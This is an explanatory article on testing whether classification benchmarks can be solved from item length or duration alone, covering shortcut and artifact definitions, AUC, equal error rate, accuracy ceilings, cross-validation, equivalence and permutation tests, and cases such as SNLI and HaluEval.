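# Length and duration checks: testing whether a classification benchmark can be solved without understanding its content

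## What a comparison of lengths is meant to show

A classification benchmark is a set of items with known labels that researchers use to measure how well a system sorts such items, such as film reviews into positive and negative or voice recordings into genuine and synthetic. People treat the score as a measure of an ability, like understanding what a review expresses. The score doesn't show that ability if a system can guess the labels from something incidental. If all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short, a program that only counted words would get every review right.

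Many researchers who release a dataset also publish a length check. They report the average number of words, sentences or seconds in each class, note that the averages are close, and conclude that a system has to understand the content to do well. The comparison takes a few minutes and is worth making, but it falls well short of supporting that conclusion.

### An example with 200 recordings

Suppose a research group asks 100 people to describe a trip they took last year, and another 100 to describe a trip they never took. (The group and its data are invented.) A system hears one recording at a time and must say whether the trip was real. The group publishes this table:

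| Class | Recordings | Mean words | Mean sentences | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trip | 100 | 61.8 | 4.3 | 24.6 |
| Invented trip | 100 | 60.9 | 4.2 | 24.1 |

Under it stands one sentence: "The classes do not differ in length, so the task requires understanding what the speaker says."

The 200 labelled recordings are the benchmark, and "real" and "invented" are its two classes. The chance level is the score a system reaches with no information about the item. Here that is 50%, whether the system flips a coin or answers "real" every time. With unequal classes, the two methods give different scores. The speech samples in *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026), for instance, fall into three classes of 34, 40 and 52. Guessing at random is right a third of the time, but always naming the largest class is right 41% of the time, so 41% is the accuracy to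 beat.

A surface measure is a quantity that a program can compute from an item without interpreting it. Examples are the number of words, sentences or negations, the duration in seconds, and the length of the silence before the first word. A length-only classifier uses only measures of length or duration as inputs.

A shortcut is a rule that predicts the label on a benchmark without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. If the invented trips ran five seconds shorter than the real ones, "short means invented" would be a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions.

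A feature that correlates with the label is an artifact if the correlation comes from how someone made the dataset and not from the task itself. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines this formally. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if item $x$ has some feature and 0 otherwise. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution the dataset makers drew from, and $\mathcal{D}^*$ the ideal distribution that represents the task. Then $f$ is an artifact if it correlates with the label in $\mathcal{D}$ but not in $\mathcal{D}^*$. In the example, $f$ could be "shorter than 20 seconds", and $\mathcal{D}^*$ would cover all the accounts of real and invented trips that people might give. Nobody can sample from $\mathcal{D}^*$ directly, which is why arguments about artifacts are often hard to settle.

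Two further numbers describe how well a measure separates the classes. The first is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random item of one class gets a higher score than a random item of the other. Suppose the score is duration. Pairing every real-trip recording with every invented-trip recording makes 10,000 pairs. If the real-trip recording is longer in 5,200 of them, counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.52. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Google's *Classification* course material points out that one can reverse the predictions when the AUC is below 0.5, so an AUC of 0.3 is as much of a leak as one of 0.7.

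The second number, common in research on synthetic speech, is the equal error rate (EER). Pick a threshold $t$ and call every recording shorter than $t$ invented. A real trip that falls below the threshold is a false alarm, and an invented trip at or above it is a miss. Raising $t$ produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so somewhere the two rates cross. In a finite dataset they may never be exactly equal, and Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, therefore take the threshold where they are closest and average them:

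$$\mathrm{EER} = \frac{P_{\text{false alarm}}(\hat t) + P_{\text{miss}}(\hat t)}{2}, \qquad \hat t = \arg\min_t \left| P_{\text{false alarm}}(t) - P_{\text{miss}}(t) \right|$$

Suppose a rule labels recordings of at least 24.3 seconds as real trips and shorter ones as invented. If it mislabels 49 of the 100 real-trip recordings and 49 of the 100 invented ones, the equal error rate (EER) of duration is 49%, close to the 50% expected by chance. An EER of 10% would mean that duration alone could be used to label 90% of the recordings correctly.

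### The argument in four premises

The group's one sentence compresses an argument with several steps. Written out, it runs:

1. Word count, sentence count and duration do not differ between the classes.
2. So no rule that uses only these measures beats chance.
3. No other shallow rule beats chance either.
4. So a system that scores above chance understands the content.

The data in the table bear on the first two premises and have no bearing on the other two.

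Even (2) does not strictly follow from (1), because the table contains only averages. If every account of a real trip had between 50 and 70 words, while half of the invented ones had about 35 and the other half about 87, the averages would still agree to within a word or so. Yet the rule "invented, unless the count lies between 50 and 70" would label all 200 recordings correctly. The AUC of word count would be only 0.5, because half of the invented accounts would rank below the real ones and half above. A rule can also combine columns, for instance by dividing words by seconds to get the speed of speech. So (2) follows if the joint distribution of the three measures is the same in both classes. Similar means are weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the statistical test.

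The argument depends most on premise (3), which has the least support. The group may have recorded the accounts of real trips in a room with a humming refrigerator and the invented ones somewhere quieter. People who are making up a trip may also say "I think" more often. A system could exploit either pattern without understanding the stories, and both patterns could exist even if the real and invented recordings had equal durations.

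Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example with the same structure. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Three rules fit the training data: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and location, because stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network learned to use location. If the experimenters had compared only the average size of stars and moons and found it equal, they would have ruled out the pixel rule but missed the location rule.

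In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define a class of tasks that meet a condition close to premise (3). In a competency problem with two classes, $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$, so no single word or measurement gives any information about the label $y$, and all the information is in how features interact. They argue that language understanding should have this property, but that data with it are very hard to collect. The travel group has checked only three features out of thousands.

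Even if we grant (3), premise (4) still needs the assumption that whatever is not shallow counts as understanding the content. Detecting strain in a speaker's voice is fairly sophisticated, but a system could do it in a language it had never encountered, and so without understanding what was said.

The group could defend the argument as far as (2), which is that a system cannot do well on these recordings by length alone. That is useful to know about a benchmark, if the full distributions support it.

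### How length differences arise

Building a dataset can easily make length correlate with a label like "real" or "invented" in several ways, even though the two may seem unrelated.

The most familiar link between length and class comes from people who write items for a given class. They fall into habits, and some of those habits add or remove words. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open another. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspect that many writers of such data made entailed sentences by removing words from the original, and merely possible ones by adding a clause about purpose. The definition of a class can also affect length. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of faulty answers from language models that use software tools, has one class for answers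 that add unsupported content, which tend to be long, and another for answers that leave content out, which tend to be short.

A small bias of this sort is enough, and Gardner and colleagues model it with a simple process. Applied to the trips, it goes like this. A writer drafts accounts of both kinds, and at first long drafts are equally common in each. Whenever a long draft turns out to be an invented trip, the writer throws it away with probability $r$ and starts again with a fresh draft of either kind. Among the long accounts that end up in the dataset, the share of real trips is then

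$$p(\text{real} \mid \text{long}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

The share is one half when $r = 0$, 56% when $r = 0.2$, and two thirds when $r = 0.5$. Collecting more data by the same process does not remove the bias, because the estimate converges to the biased value.

Classes can also differ in length unintentionally when people supply one class and a language model supplies the other, because the two have different default lengths. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) counts models that write synthetic data among the sources of artifacts, along with human crowd workers. Benchmarks of truthfulness can have this problem if they pair a reference answer from a publication with a false answer written by a model. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical benchmark built this way.

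With audio, the way the files are cut can make one class longer than the other. Suppose one assistant trims the real-trip recordings to the first and last word, while another leaves two seconds of silence at each end of the invented ones. The word and sentence columns of the table stay the same, but the durations in the last column now differ by about four seconds. In synthetic speech, the amount of silence can differ without any cutting. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) attributes unequal shares of silence to the different processes that produce human and artificial recordings. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) treats silence as a legitimate part of a recording and sees a problem only when one class has much more of it than the other.

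### Three distinctions

A cue is available if it predicts the label in the data, and used if a given model's answers depend on it. A length-only classifier that beats chance shows that length is available, but not that any other model uses it. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) say that their own classifier on surface measures provides evidence about the data, not about the detectors that people run on them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, offer a thought experiment in which a person learns a task from examples that happen to permit cheating. The person may still learn to do the task properly if the examples also contain the information needed to do so. Testing whether a particular model uses length requires an intervention, such as adding silence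 to the recordings and checking whether its answers change. However, if length alone gets 52% and a system gets 90%, length alone cannot explain the system's score.

An artifact and real evidence can look identical in a table. Suppose the recordings of invented trips are three seconds shorter on average. One possible reason is that people who never went anywhere run out of details. New speakers would then show the same gap, and it would be legitimate evidence for lie detection. Another possible reason is the way the assistant trimmed the recordings, in which case the gap would disappear if somebody else edited them. Even real evidence can be a shortcut. Gardner and colleagues discuss the word "amazing" in film reviews. It does go with positive reviews, so it is useful for sorting them, but it is misleading in a test of whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. We can't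 tell from the recordings whether the travel group wants accurate sorting or a test of understanding, though its sentence about "understanding what the speaker says" suggests the latter.

Ruling out one rule also does not certify a dataset. A length-only classifier that scores 80% proves that the benchmark is flawed, but one that scores 50% rules out only one kind of rule. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, make the same point about classifiers that see only part of each item. When such a classifier fails, it means that the dataset "is not broken in one specific way". Trying more rules is useful, and each one that fails adds some evidence. But Feng and colleagues doubt that anyone could finish the list, because a person who could write down every test a model would have to pass would already have a rule-based program that solves the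 task.

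## How to test whether length predicts the class

The travel group can use data to test its second premise, that no rule using only word count, sentence count or duration beats chance. The group would have to define what each measure counts, plot it separately for the two classes, estimate how well it predicts the class, and work out how far off that estimate could be. Reporting only a table of averages would be a weak substitute for the plots and would leave out the last two steps.

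### Deciding what to count

Two programs can give different word counts for the same text. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026), a study of articles in the journal PLOS ONE, compared several counting rules and kept the one that came closest to manual counts. That rule counts any run of two or more characters between spaces as a word, which excludes stray table borders but also "I" and "a". This hardly matters for scientific articles, but it could matter for travel stories, which use "I" often, if people use the word less when they are making the story up.

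Measuring the length of speech transcripts requires more decisions about what to count. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* leaves out "uh" and "um", word fragments, and side remarks such as "I don't know", but keeps repeated words. If people in one class hesitate more, counting or excluding "um" can determine which class appears to have longer transcripts.

Sentence counts are even less reliable, because a program has to guess where sentences end. *PlainPairs* (2026), a corpus of US medicine labels, tests a rule that flags long sentences. On flattened text, only 8 of 20 flagged sentences were actually long, because the items in bulleted lists had run together. On text that kept its structure, 19 of 20 were. A recording has no full stops, so a transcript's sentence count depends on whoever punctuated it.

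Duration can mean the length of the file or only the time when somebody is speaking. Computing both is useful because if the classes differ in file length but not in speaking time, the difference probably comes from silence.

When the concern is a particular model, length should also be measured on the input that model receives. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, count tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads, and cut each text at the model's maximum input. This cut can hide a length difference between classes. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports that real articles in the fake-news dataset WELFake average 679 words and fake ones 893, but a model that reads at most 512 tokens would receive many articles from both classes at the same length.

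### What recent dataset papers report

For *MuSaG*, Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025) collected 214 statements from German satirical television shows and had people label each as sarcastic or not. They report the mean and standard deviation of length, in words and in seconds, for each class. They do not claim that the lengths match or test whether they do.

In *AudioTrace*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,285 YouTube recordings to test whether an auditor can tell which recordings a model was trained on. They chose at random which recordings went into training. They describe the durations of the two groups as closely matched and support this with a classifier that uses only average pitch and duration.

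In *SoundMind*, Diao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a dataset of 6,446 spoken logic problems, each labelled by whether a conclusion follows from its premises. They show a histogram of durations for each label and conclude that a model can't rely on duration patterns and has to develop "genuine cross-modal understanding". They report no test of this, and their own description of the data gives some reason to doubt it. About 45% of all items are "entailed", but the share is 56.9% among training recordings of 480 to 540 seconds. A rule that always answered "not entailed" would therefore be slightly more accurate if it switched to "entailed" in that range. If a tenth of the recordings fell there, accuracy would rise by 1.4 percentage points.

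The histograms seem to show the durations of the model-written spoken answers rather than the spoken problems. Most of the durations lie between 3 and 12 minutes, and the answers average about ten minutes, while the problems average about one. A system taking the test hears only the problem, and the paper doesn't give problem durations by label.

*SEA-NLI* (2026), a natural language inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, goes further by scoring a length rule. The rule labels the longest hypotheses as entailed, the medium ones as contradictory and the shortest ones as neutral. Its score is a weighted F1, which combines the share of a class's items that the rule finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class, then averages the results in proportion to class size. With three classes of similar size, guessing would get about 33%.

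| Paper | Length figures by class | Test of the length claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scott and colleagues | Sarcastic: 24.15 ± 11.32 words, 9.56 ± 4.68 s. Not sarcastic: 21.18 ± 7.78 words, 8.65 ± 2.89 s | None, and no claim |
| Sun and colleagues | In training: 138.3 ± 35.2 s. Not in training: 136.7 ± 35.0 s | Pitch-and-duration classifier: 51.25% accuracy |
| Diao and colleagues | Histograms, no averages by class | None |
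| *SEA-NLI* | Average hypothesis lengths, plotted | One fixed rule: F1 of 39.02% on the normal set, 54.04% on the hard set |

Of these scores, 39% is above chance and 54% is far above it, so length partly predicts the class. *SEA-NLI* concludes that length is an insufficient predictor and suggests that the dataset therefore requires deeper semantic understanding, but the scores show only that length doesn't solve the task completely.

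### The best score that length allows

Suppose we knew exactly how often each length $\ell$ occurs in each of two equally large classes. Call these distributions $p(\ell)$ and $q(\ell)$. The best possible rule looks at an item's length and names the class in which that length is more common. Its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell}\max\big(p(\ell),\,q(\ell)\big) \;=\; \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell}\big|p(\ell)-q(\ell)\big|$$

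The two sides are equal because the larger of two numbers is half of their sum plus half of their difference, and $p$ and $q$ each sum to 1. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no length occurs in both classes. With a TV of 0.1, the best accuracy is 55%. The best accuracy is a ceiling for every classifier that uses only this measure, so premise (2) is about this ceiling.

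For $k$ equally large classes with distributions $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the ceiling is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell}\max_i\, p_i(\ell)$$

which runs from $1/k$ to 1. If the classes differ in size, each $p_i$ is multiplied by the share of items in its class, and the $1/k$ in front disappears.

When the two length distributions are plotted on the same axes, each with a total area of 1, the area they share is $1-\mathrm{TV}$. Baillargeon and Lamontagne recommend the overlap of the length distributions as a simple estimate of how bad the problem is. They report an overlap of 92% for positive and negative Amazon reviews, and 87% for Yelp reviews. If their overlap is the shared area, a classifier using only length could reach at most 54% accuracy on Amazon and 56.5% on Yelp.

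Cumulative curves, which show what share of a class is at or below each length, can also help. If $D$ is the largest vertical gap between the curves of two equally large classes, the best rule with a single cut-off has accuracy $(1+D)/2$, and its cut-off is the length where that gap occurs. Baillargeon and Lamontagne searched directly for the most accurate cut-off and found it at 92 tokens for Amazon and 127 for Yelp.

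If both distributions are normal with the same spread, everything depends on one number $d$, the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The best rule puts a cut-off halfway between the means, so each mean is $d/2$ standard deviations from it, and

$$\text{best accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

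The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the AUC compares two random items, one from each class, and the difference between their lengths varies more than either length does.

| Gap between means, $d$ | AUC | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.540 |
| 0.3 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.599 |
| 1.0 | 0.760 | 0.691 |

The travel group's table gave mean durations of 24.6 and 24.1 seconds but no standard deviations, so a reader can't tell how well duration predicts the class. If the standard deviation within each class is about 5 seconds, then $d=0.1$ and the best accuracy from duration alone is 52%. If every speaker stopped close to a time limit and the standard deviation is only 1 second, then $d=0.5$ and the best accuracy is 60%.

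### Equal averages can hide a perfect rule

The formulas for normal distributions don't work when the two classes' length distributions have different shapes. Suppose every item in class A has 100 words, and items in class B have 60 or 140 words equally often. Both means are 100 and the AUC of word count is 0.5, much as in the earlier example with invented trips of about 35 or 87 words. But a single cut-off that labels everything above 120 words B reaches 75% accuracy, because it gets all of A and half of B right. The rule "A if the count is between 80 and 120" reaches 100%. The cumulative curves give $D=0.5$, and TV is 1.

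Real data have milder versions of this. In the sarcasm data of Scott and colleagues, the means differ by about 0.3 standard deviations, which corresponds to 56% accuracy in the table above. But the sarcastic statements also vary more in length, with a standard deviation of 11.3 words against 7.8. If both distributions were normal with these means and spreads, the best rule would call a statement sarcastic when it has fewer than about 8 words or more than about 29. With classes of equal size, this rule would be right 60% of the time, so the unequal spread adds about four points to the accuracy that the difference in means allows. Word counts are probably skewed, so 60% is a rough estimate, and the individual counts would give a better one.

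Measures that match one at a time can also separate the classes together. Take four equally common kinds of recording:

| Class | Words | Seconds | Words per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 2.50 |
| A | 150 | 60 | 2.50 |
| B | 100 | 60 | 1.67 |
| B | 150 | 40 | 3.75 |

In both class A and class B, half the recordings have 100 words and the rest have 150, and in both, half last 40 seconds and the rest last 60. Separate plots of words and seconds would be identical for A and B, so neither measure alone predicts the class better than chance. Together they always identify the class, because every recording in A has 2.5 words per second and none in B does. A scatter plot of words against seconds would show this.

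The corpus used in *Optimizing Speech-Input Length for Speaker-Independent Depression Classification* (Rutowski, Harati and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this situation. It consists of recordings of people answering questions from a software program about topics such as work and home life. The speakers could talk freely, and their answers averaged about 125 words. Afterwards they filled in a standard depression questionnaire, and a score of 10 or more put all of a speaker's answers from that session in the "depressed" class. The researchers plotted the lengths by class and by training and test set. They describe the class distributions as similar and the data as well matched, but they judged this by eye, without a statistical test.

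Plotting whole distributions is better evidence than comparing two averages, since it would have revealed, for instance, a class split between very short and very long answers. But each plot covers a single measure, and the same researchers found that depressed speakers talk about 5 words per minute more slowly. At the corpus's overall rate of 143 words per minute, a 125-word answer takes about 52 seconds, and the slower rate adds nearly two seconds. So if the classes match in words, they can't match perfectly in seconds. The leak is probably small, since the researchers themselves call the effect small. Their later analyses convert words to seconds at one rate for everybody, which is reasonable for their purpose but would hide this difference from anyone checking durations.

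Their main results concern how much speech a system needs to detect depression, rather than whether length predicts the class. Their classifiers did much worse on answers shorter than 30 to 50 words, and extra length stopped helping at about 250 words per answer. This would be true even if the two classes had identical length distributions, so length can affect scores even when a length check finds no difference between the classes.

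### Fitting a length-only classifier

We don't know $p$ and $q$ exactly, and plugging histograms straight into the formula for TV tends to overstate how well length predicts the class. Suppose two classes have the same distribution of lengths, and we sort 100 items from each into ten equally likely bins. By luck, some bins will contain more of one class and some more of the other. A rule that names the majority class in each bin would appear to be right about 58% of the time, although the true maximum is 50%. Narrower bins raise the apparent accuracy further. If no two recordings have the same duration to the millisecond, one-millisecond bins raise it to 100%.

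The remedy is to score the rule on items that weren't used to choose it. Five-fold cross-validation does this by splitting the data into five parts, fitting the classifier on four, scoring it on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been used once for scoring. The inputs are word count, sentence count, total duration and speaking time. Ratios such as words per second are also worth adding.

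The choice of classifier affects which length patterns the test can detect. Logistic regression, the usual choice, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. With word count as its only input, it can represent "longer means B" but not "unusually long or unusually short means B", so it would find nothing in the data with 60, 100 and 140 words. Adding the square of each measure lets it represent both patterns. A decision tree can also do so, because it can split the data at several lengths. Sun and colleagues used a classifier with the same limitation as plain logistic regression, so their 51.25% doesn't exclude an interval rule, though the random assignment of labels makes one unlikely. A fixed rule like the one in *SEA-NLI* is even more limited, because somebody has to guess the right order of the classes in advance, and its score is only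 a lower bound on how well length can predict the class.

Related items, such as several statements by one person, have to stay together in either the training data or the test data. Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, put 41 collections of truthful and deceptive statements into a common format and kept participant identifiers so that users can do this. If each person in the travel study had told ten stories, all real or all invented, a flexible classifier could learn that stories of about 41 seconds are real because one man's training stories were real and about that long. It would then classify his test stories correctly if they were of similar length. This would raise the score even if length didn't help classify stories by new speakers.

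If each person had instead told one real and one invented story, the score would be too low rather than too high. The classifier would learn from the talkative man's real story that stories of that length are real, and then mislabel his invented story, which is just as long. A leak could then go unnoticed. The same applies to question-and-answer benchmarks. When Namjoo and colleagues audited surface features, they kept the true and false answer to each question in the same part.

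The accuracy should appear next to the score for always naming the most common class, which is 56% in the sarcasm data (120 of the 214 statements are sarcastic). When the classes are very unequal, a classifier can match that baseline by ignoring the input, and accuracy is then a poor measure of whether length ranks the items. Namjoo and colleagues rely on AUC for this reason. The AUC should be computed from the classifier's output, because the AUC of raw length would miss any rule with two cut-offs.

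A score also needs a confidence interval. *Style over Substance* (2026), an audit of a benchmark where judges choose the better of two descriptions of an emotion, fits a length-only logistic regression to 563 pairs and gets a weighted F1 of 79.7. It then repeatedly draws pairs at random with replacement from the held-out predictions and recomputes the score each time. The 95% interval is 76.4 to 83.1, so length is clearly an available cue there. When several items come from one speaker, one should redraw speakers instead of items, or the interval will be too narrow. For the classifier of Sun and colleagues, a test half of about 640 recordings gives an interval of roughly 47% to 55%.

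Another test is to remove length from a classifier that uses many measures and see how much its accuracy changes. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* applies this test to speech from people who have a language disorder after a stroke. Each speaker explained how to make a sandwich, described a series of pictures and retold the story of Cinderella. The classifier used length, vocabulary and hesitation measures to predict which of the three tasks a sample came from, with all of a speaker's samples in the same fold. Its accuracy was 61%, compared with 41% for always choosing the most common task. Removing the total number of words and the number of different words lowered accuracy to 52%.

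The nine-point drop measures only what these two counts add to the other measures, and length alone would probably account for more. The median Cinderella story in the full sample had 191 words, while the medians for the other two tasks were 28 and 35, so a single cut-off would identify many of the stories. Some of that information remains in the other measures, such as words per utterance and the rate of hesitations, because people retelling a long story from memory also hesitate more. The refitted model still recognised 79% of the Cinderella samples, as before, but it lost most of its ability to tell the two short tasks apart, where its accuracy fell to about a third. Removing word count could also leave accuracy unchanged because duration or some other measure carries the same information. Refitting is therefore a useful supplement to a length-only classifier but can't replace it.

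### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A t-test on word counts can't show that the classes have the same average length, though some researchers report no difference when the p-value is above 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true averages were equal. With few items, even a large difference can give a p-value above 0.05.

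Suppose a dataset has 50 items per class and a true gap in mean length of 0.3 standard deviations, enough for a length rule to reach 56% accuracy. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/50}=0.2$ standard deviations, so the expected test statistic is $0.3/0.2=1.5$. Significance requires about 1.98, so the test detects the gap only about 32% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 175 items per class. Smaller datasets miss such gaps more often, so a nonsignificant result from one is weaker evidence that lengths match.

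An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. One first chooses a margin $\varepsilon$, the smallest difference that would matter. The usual method is called two one-sided tests (TOST), and *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) states its hypotheses as

$$H_0: |\mu_1-\mu_2|\ge\varepsilon \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: |\mu_1-\mu_2|<\varepsilon$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the true means. The starting assumption is now that the classes do differ by at least the margin. One test tries to reject a difference of $+\varepsilon$ or more, and the other a difference of $-\varepsilon$ or less. If both succeed at the 5% level, the means are equivalent within the margin. There's an easier way to carry this out, which *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes: compute the 90% confidence interval of the difference and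 see whether all of it lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$.

That paper compares listeners' ratings of two systems on a five-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.25 points. The interval runs from +0.002 to +0.229, so the systems count as equivalent even though the whole interval is above zero. The method should allow this, because equivalence means only that any difference is too small to matter, and a small difference may still be real.

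The hard part is choosing the margin. The translation study uses about 0.2 standard deviations. The audio study uses about 0.28 and mentions half a standard deviation as a common rule of thumb. For a length check, a more direct way is to choose the margin by how accurate it allows a length rule to be. If the distributions are roughly normal with equal spread, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations allows a length rule to be right 54% of the time. Half a standard deviation allows 60%, which is a lot on a benchmark where good systems score 70%.

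With a margin of 0.2, the published figures for two of the datasets above give quite different results:

| Dataset | Difference in mean duration | 90% interval | Margin (0.2 SD) | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1.6 s | −1.6 to 4.8 s | 7.0 s | Yes |
| Scott and colleagues | 0.91 s | 0.05 to 1.77 s | 0.80 s | No |

An ordinary two-sided t-test on the sarcasm durations gives a p-value of about 0.08. Reporting that sarcastic and non-sarcastic statements "did not differ significantly in duration" would be correct by the usual convention but misleading, because the data are compatible with a gap of more than twice the margin. For word counts, the p-value is about 0.02, so even the ordinary test finds a difference. These calculations treat the 214 statements as independent, but the statements come from only four shows, whose presenters presumably have their own habits,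 so the real uncertainty is larger.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. With 100 recordings per class, the 90% interval extends 0.23 standard deviations to each side of the observed difference, so the test couldn't show equivalence within 0.2 standard deviations for the travel group even if its two averages were identical. The group would need at least 136 recordings per class for the test to be able to show equivalence, and about 430 for it to do so 80% of the time when there is truly no difference.

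TOST in this form also compares only means, so given enough items, it would pass the example in which one class has 100-word items and the other has items of 60 or 140 words. To cover other patterns, one can apply the same reasoning to the score of a length-only classifier and check whether the upper end of its confidence interval is low enough. An AUC of 0.52 from 100 recordings per class has a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.60. The group could report this as "length gives an AUC of at most about 0.60". This is weaker than the statement under its table, but the data support it. With 1,000 recordings per class, the interval would be about 0.49 to 0.55.

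A permutation test checks only whether a classifier's score could be due to chance. Each run shuffles the labels at random, repeats the entire procedure, including the fitting, and records the score. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what scores the procedure produces when length and label are unrelated. If 12 of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is $(12+1)/(1000+1)$, or about 0.013. The shuffling must preserve the structure of the data. If every speaker told one real and one invented story, it should swap labels only within each speaker's pair. If all of a speaker's stories have the same label, they should still share a label after shuffling.

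Shuffling also takes care of baselines that aren't where one would expect them. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can count how often a letter occurs in a word. The answer is one, two or three, and the test has 66 examples for each combination of answer and word length, so word length carries no information about the answer by design. One would expect a length-only predictor to score 33%. It scores 25.1%, and always naming the most common answer scores 27.1%. A likely reason is that when the answers are exactly balanced overall, an answer that is slightly too common in the examples used for fitting is slightly too rare in the rest. Shuffled labels would show the same dip. (The set of letters in the word, another surface cue, still reaches 40.4%.)

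A non-significant permutation test has the same weakness as a non-significant t-test, so it needs to be reported with a confidence interval. With very large datasets, both tests will give significant results for differences too small to help predict the class. This would probably happen with the depression corpus, whose test set has 3,144 answers from the depressed class and 11,366 from the other, from about 3,000 sessions. Even if one counts sessions instead of answers, the 95% interval for a difference in mean length would extend less than 0.1 standard deviations to each side. Rutowski and colleagues could have replaced "well matched" with a tight numerical bound, in words and in seconds, with almost no extra work.

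## Text benchmarks in which length gave the label away

In several widely used text benchmarks, the classes differ so much in length that a single length cut-off classifies items better than chance, in one case by more than 40 percentage points. In the two best-documented cases, people wrote each item to fit an assigned class, and the way they did this made some classes longer than others.

### Hypotheses that crowd workers wrote

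The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from 2015, consists of sentence pairs. One sentence, the premise, is a photo caption. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, read the premise and wrote three more sentences, called hypotheses: one that is definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that is definitely not true (contradiction). Their instructions contained an example:

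| Role | Sentence | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Two dogs are running through a field. | 7 |
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | 4 |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | 8 |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | 7 |

Gururangan and colleagues think this example influenced the workers, since "outdoors" and "animal" are among the words most typical of entailments in the corpus. In the corpus, as in the example, entailments also tend to be the shortest hypotheses and neutral ones the longest.

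The example may not be needed to explain this, because the task itself makes it easy to delete words for one class and add them for another. Deleting words from a true description usually leaves it true, so a worker in a hurry can write an entailment by shortening the premise. For instance, "two dogs are running through a field" entails "dogs are running". A neutral hypothesis has to claim something the premise leaves open, and an easy way to write one is to keep the scene and add a purpose, a cause or an adjective, which takes extra words. For a contradiction, the worker can swap one activity for another, which need not change the length much.

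In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. The three classes are about equally common, so each would make up about a third of the hypotheses at any length if length were unrelated to the label. Length is therefore a modest cue, since a rule based on it would still be wrong about half the time even on the longest and shortest hypotheses.

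Gururangan and colleagues tested whether workers deleted words by counting the hypotheses whose words all appear in the premise. This was true of 8.8% of entailments and only 0.2% of the other two classes. More than 90% of entailments contain at least one new word, so deletion alone explains only a small part of the pattern. Replacing "two dogs" with "animals" also shortens a sentence, but the count does not include such changes.

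In their later audit of surface features, Namjoo and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.591 for SNLI from word count and five other measures. But an AUC compares two classes, and they used 6,607 hypotheses, about two thirds of a standard SNLI test set, which suggests that they left out the neutral class and with it the largest length difference in the corpus.

### False answers that a language model wrote

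The length difference is much larger in *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark about hallucinations, statements by a language model that conflict with its source or that nobody can verify. Li, Cheng and colleagues took 10,000 questions with correct answers from an existing dataset and had ChatGPT write a false answer to each. They also had it write false versions of 10,000 dialogue replies and 10,000 summaries of news articles. In the question-answering part, a system is given a question with either the correct or the false answer, picked at random, and must classify the answer as containing a hallucination or not. Chance accuracy is 50%.

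Li and colleagues wanted false answers that were hard to spot, so they had ChatGPT write two for each question, using two versions of the instructions, and then choose the more plausible one. The instructions allowed a false answer to have only about five words more than the correct one. But the correct answers average 2.3 words, so a false answer could be three times as long and still obey the limit. The false answers average 11.2 words, so ChatGPT often exceeded it. A reader would hardly suspect this from the paper's sample item, where the correct answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

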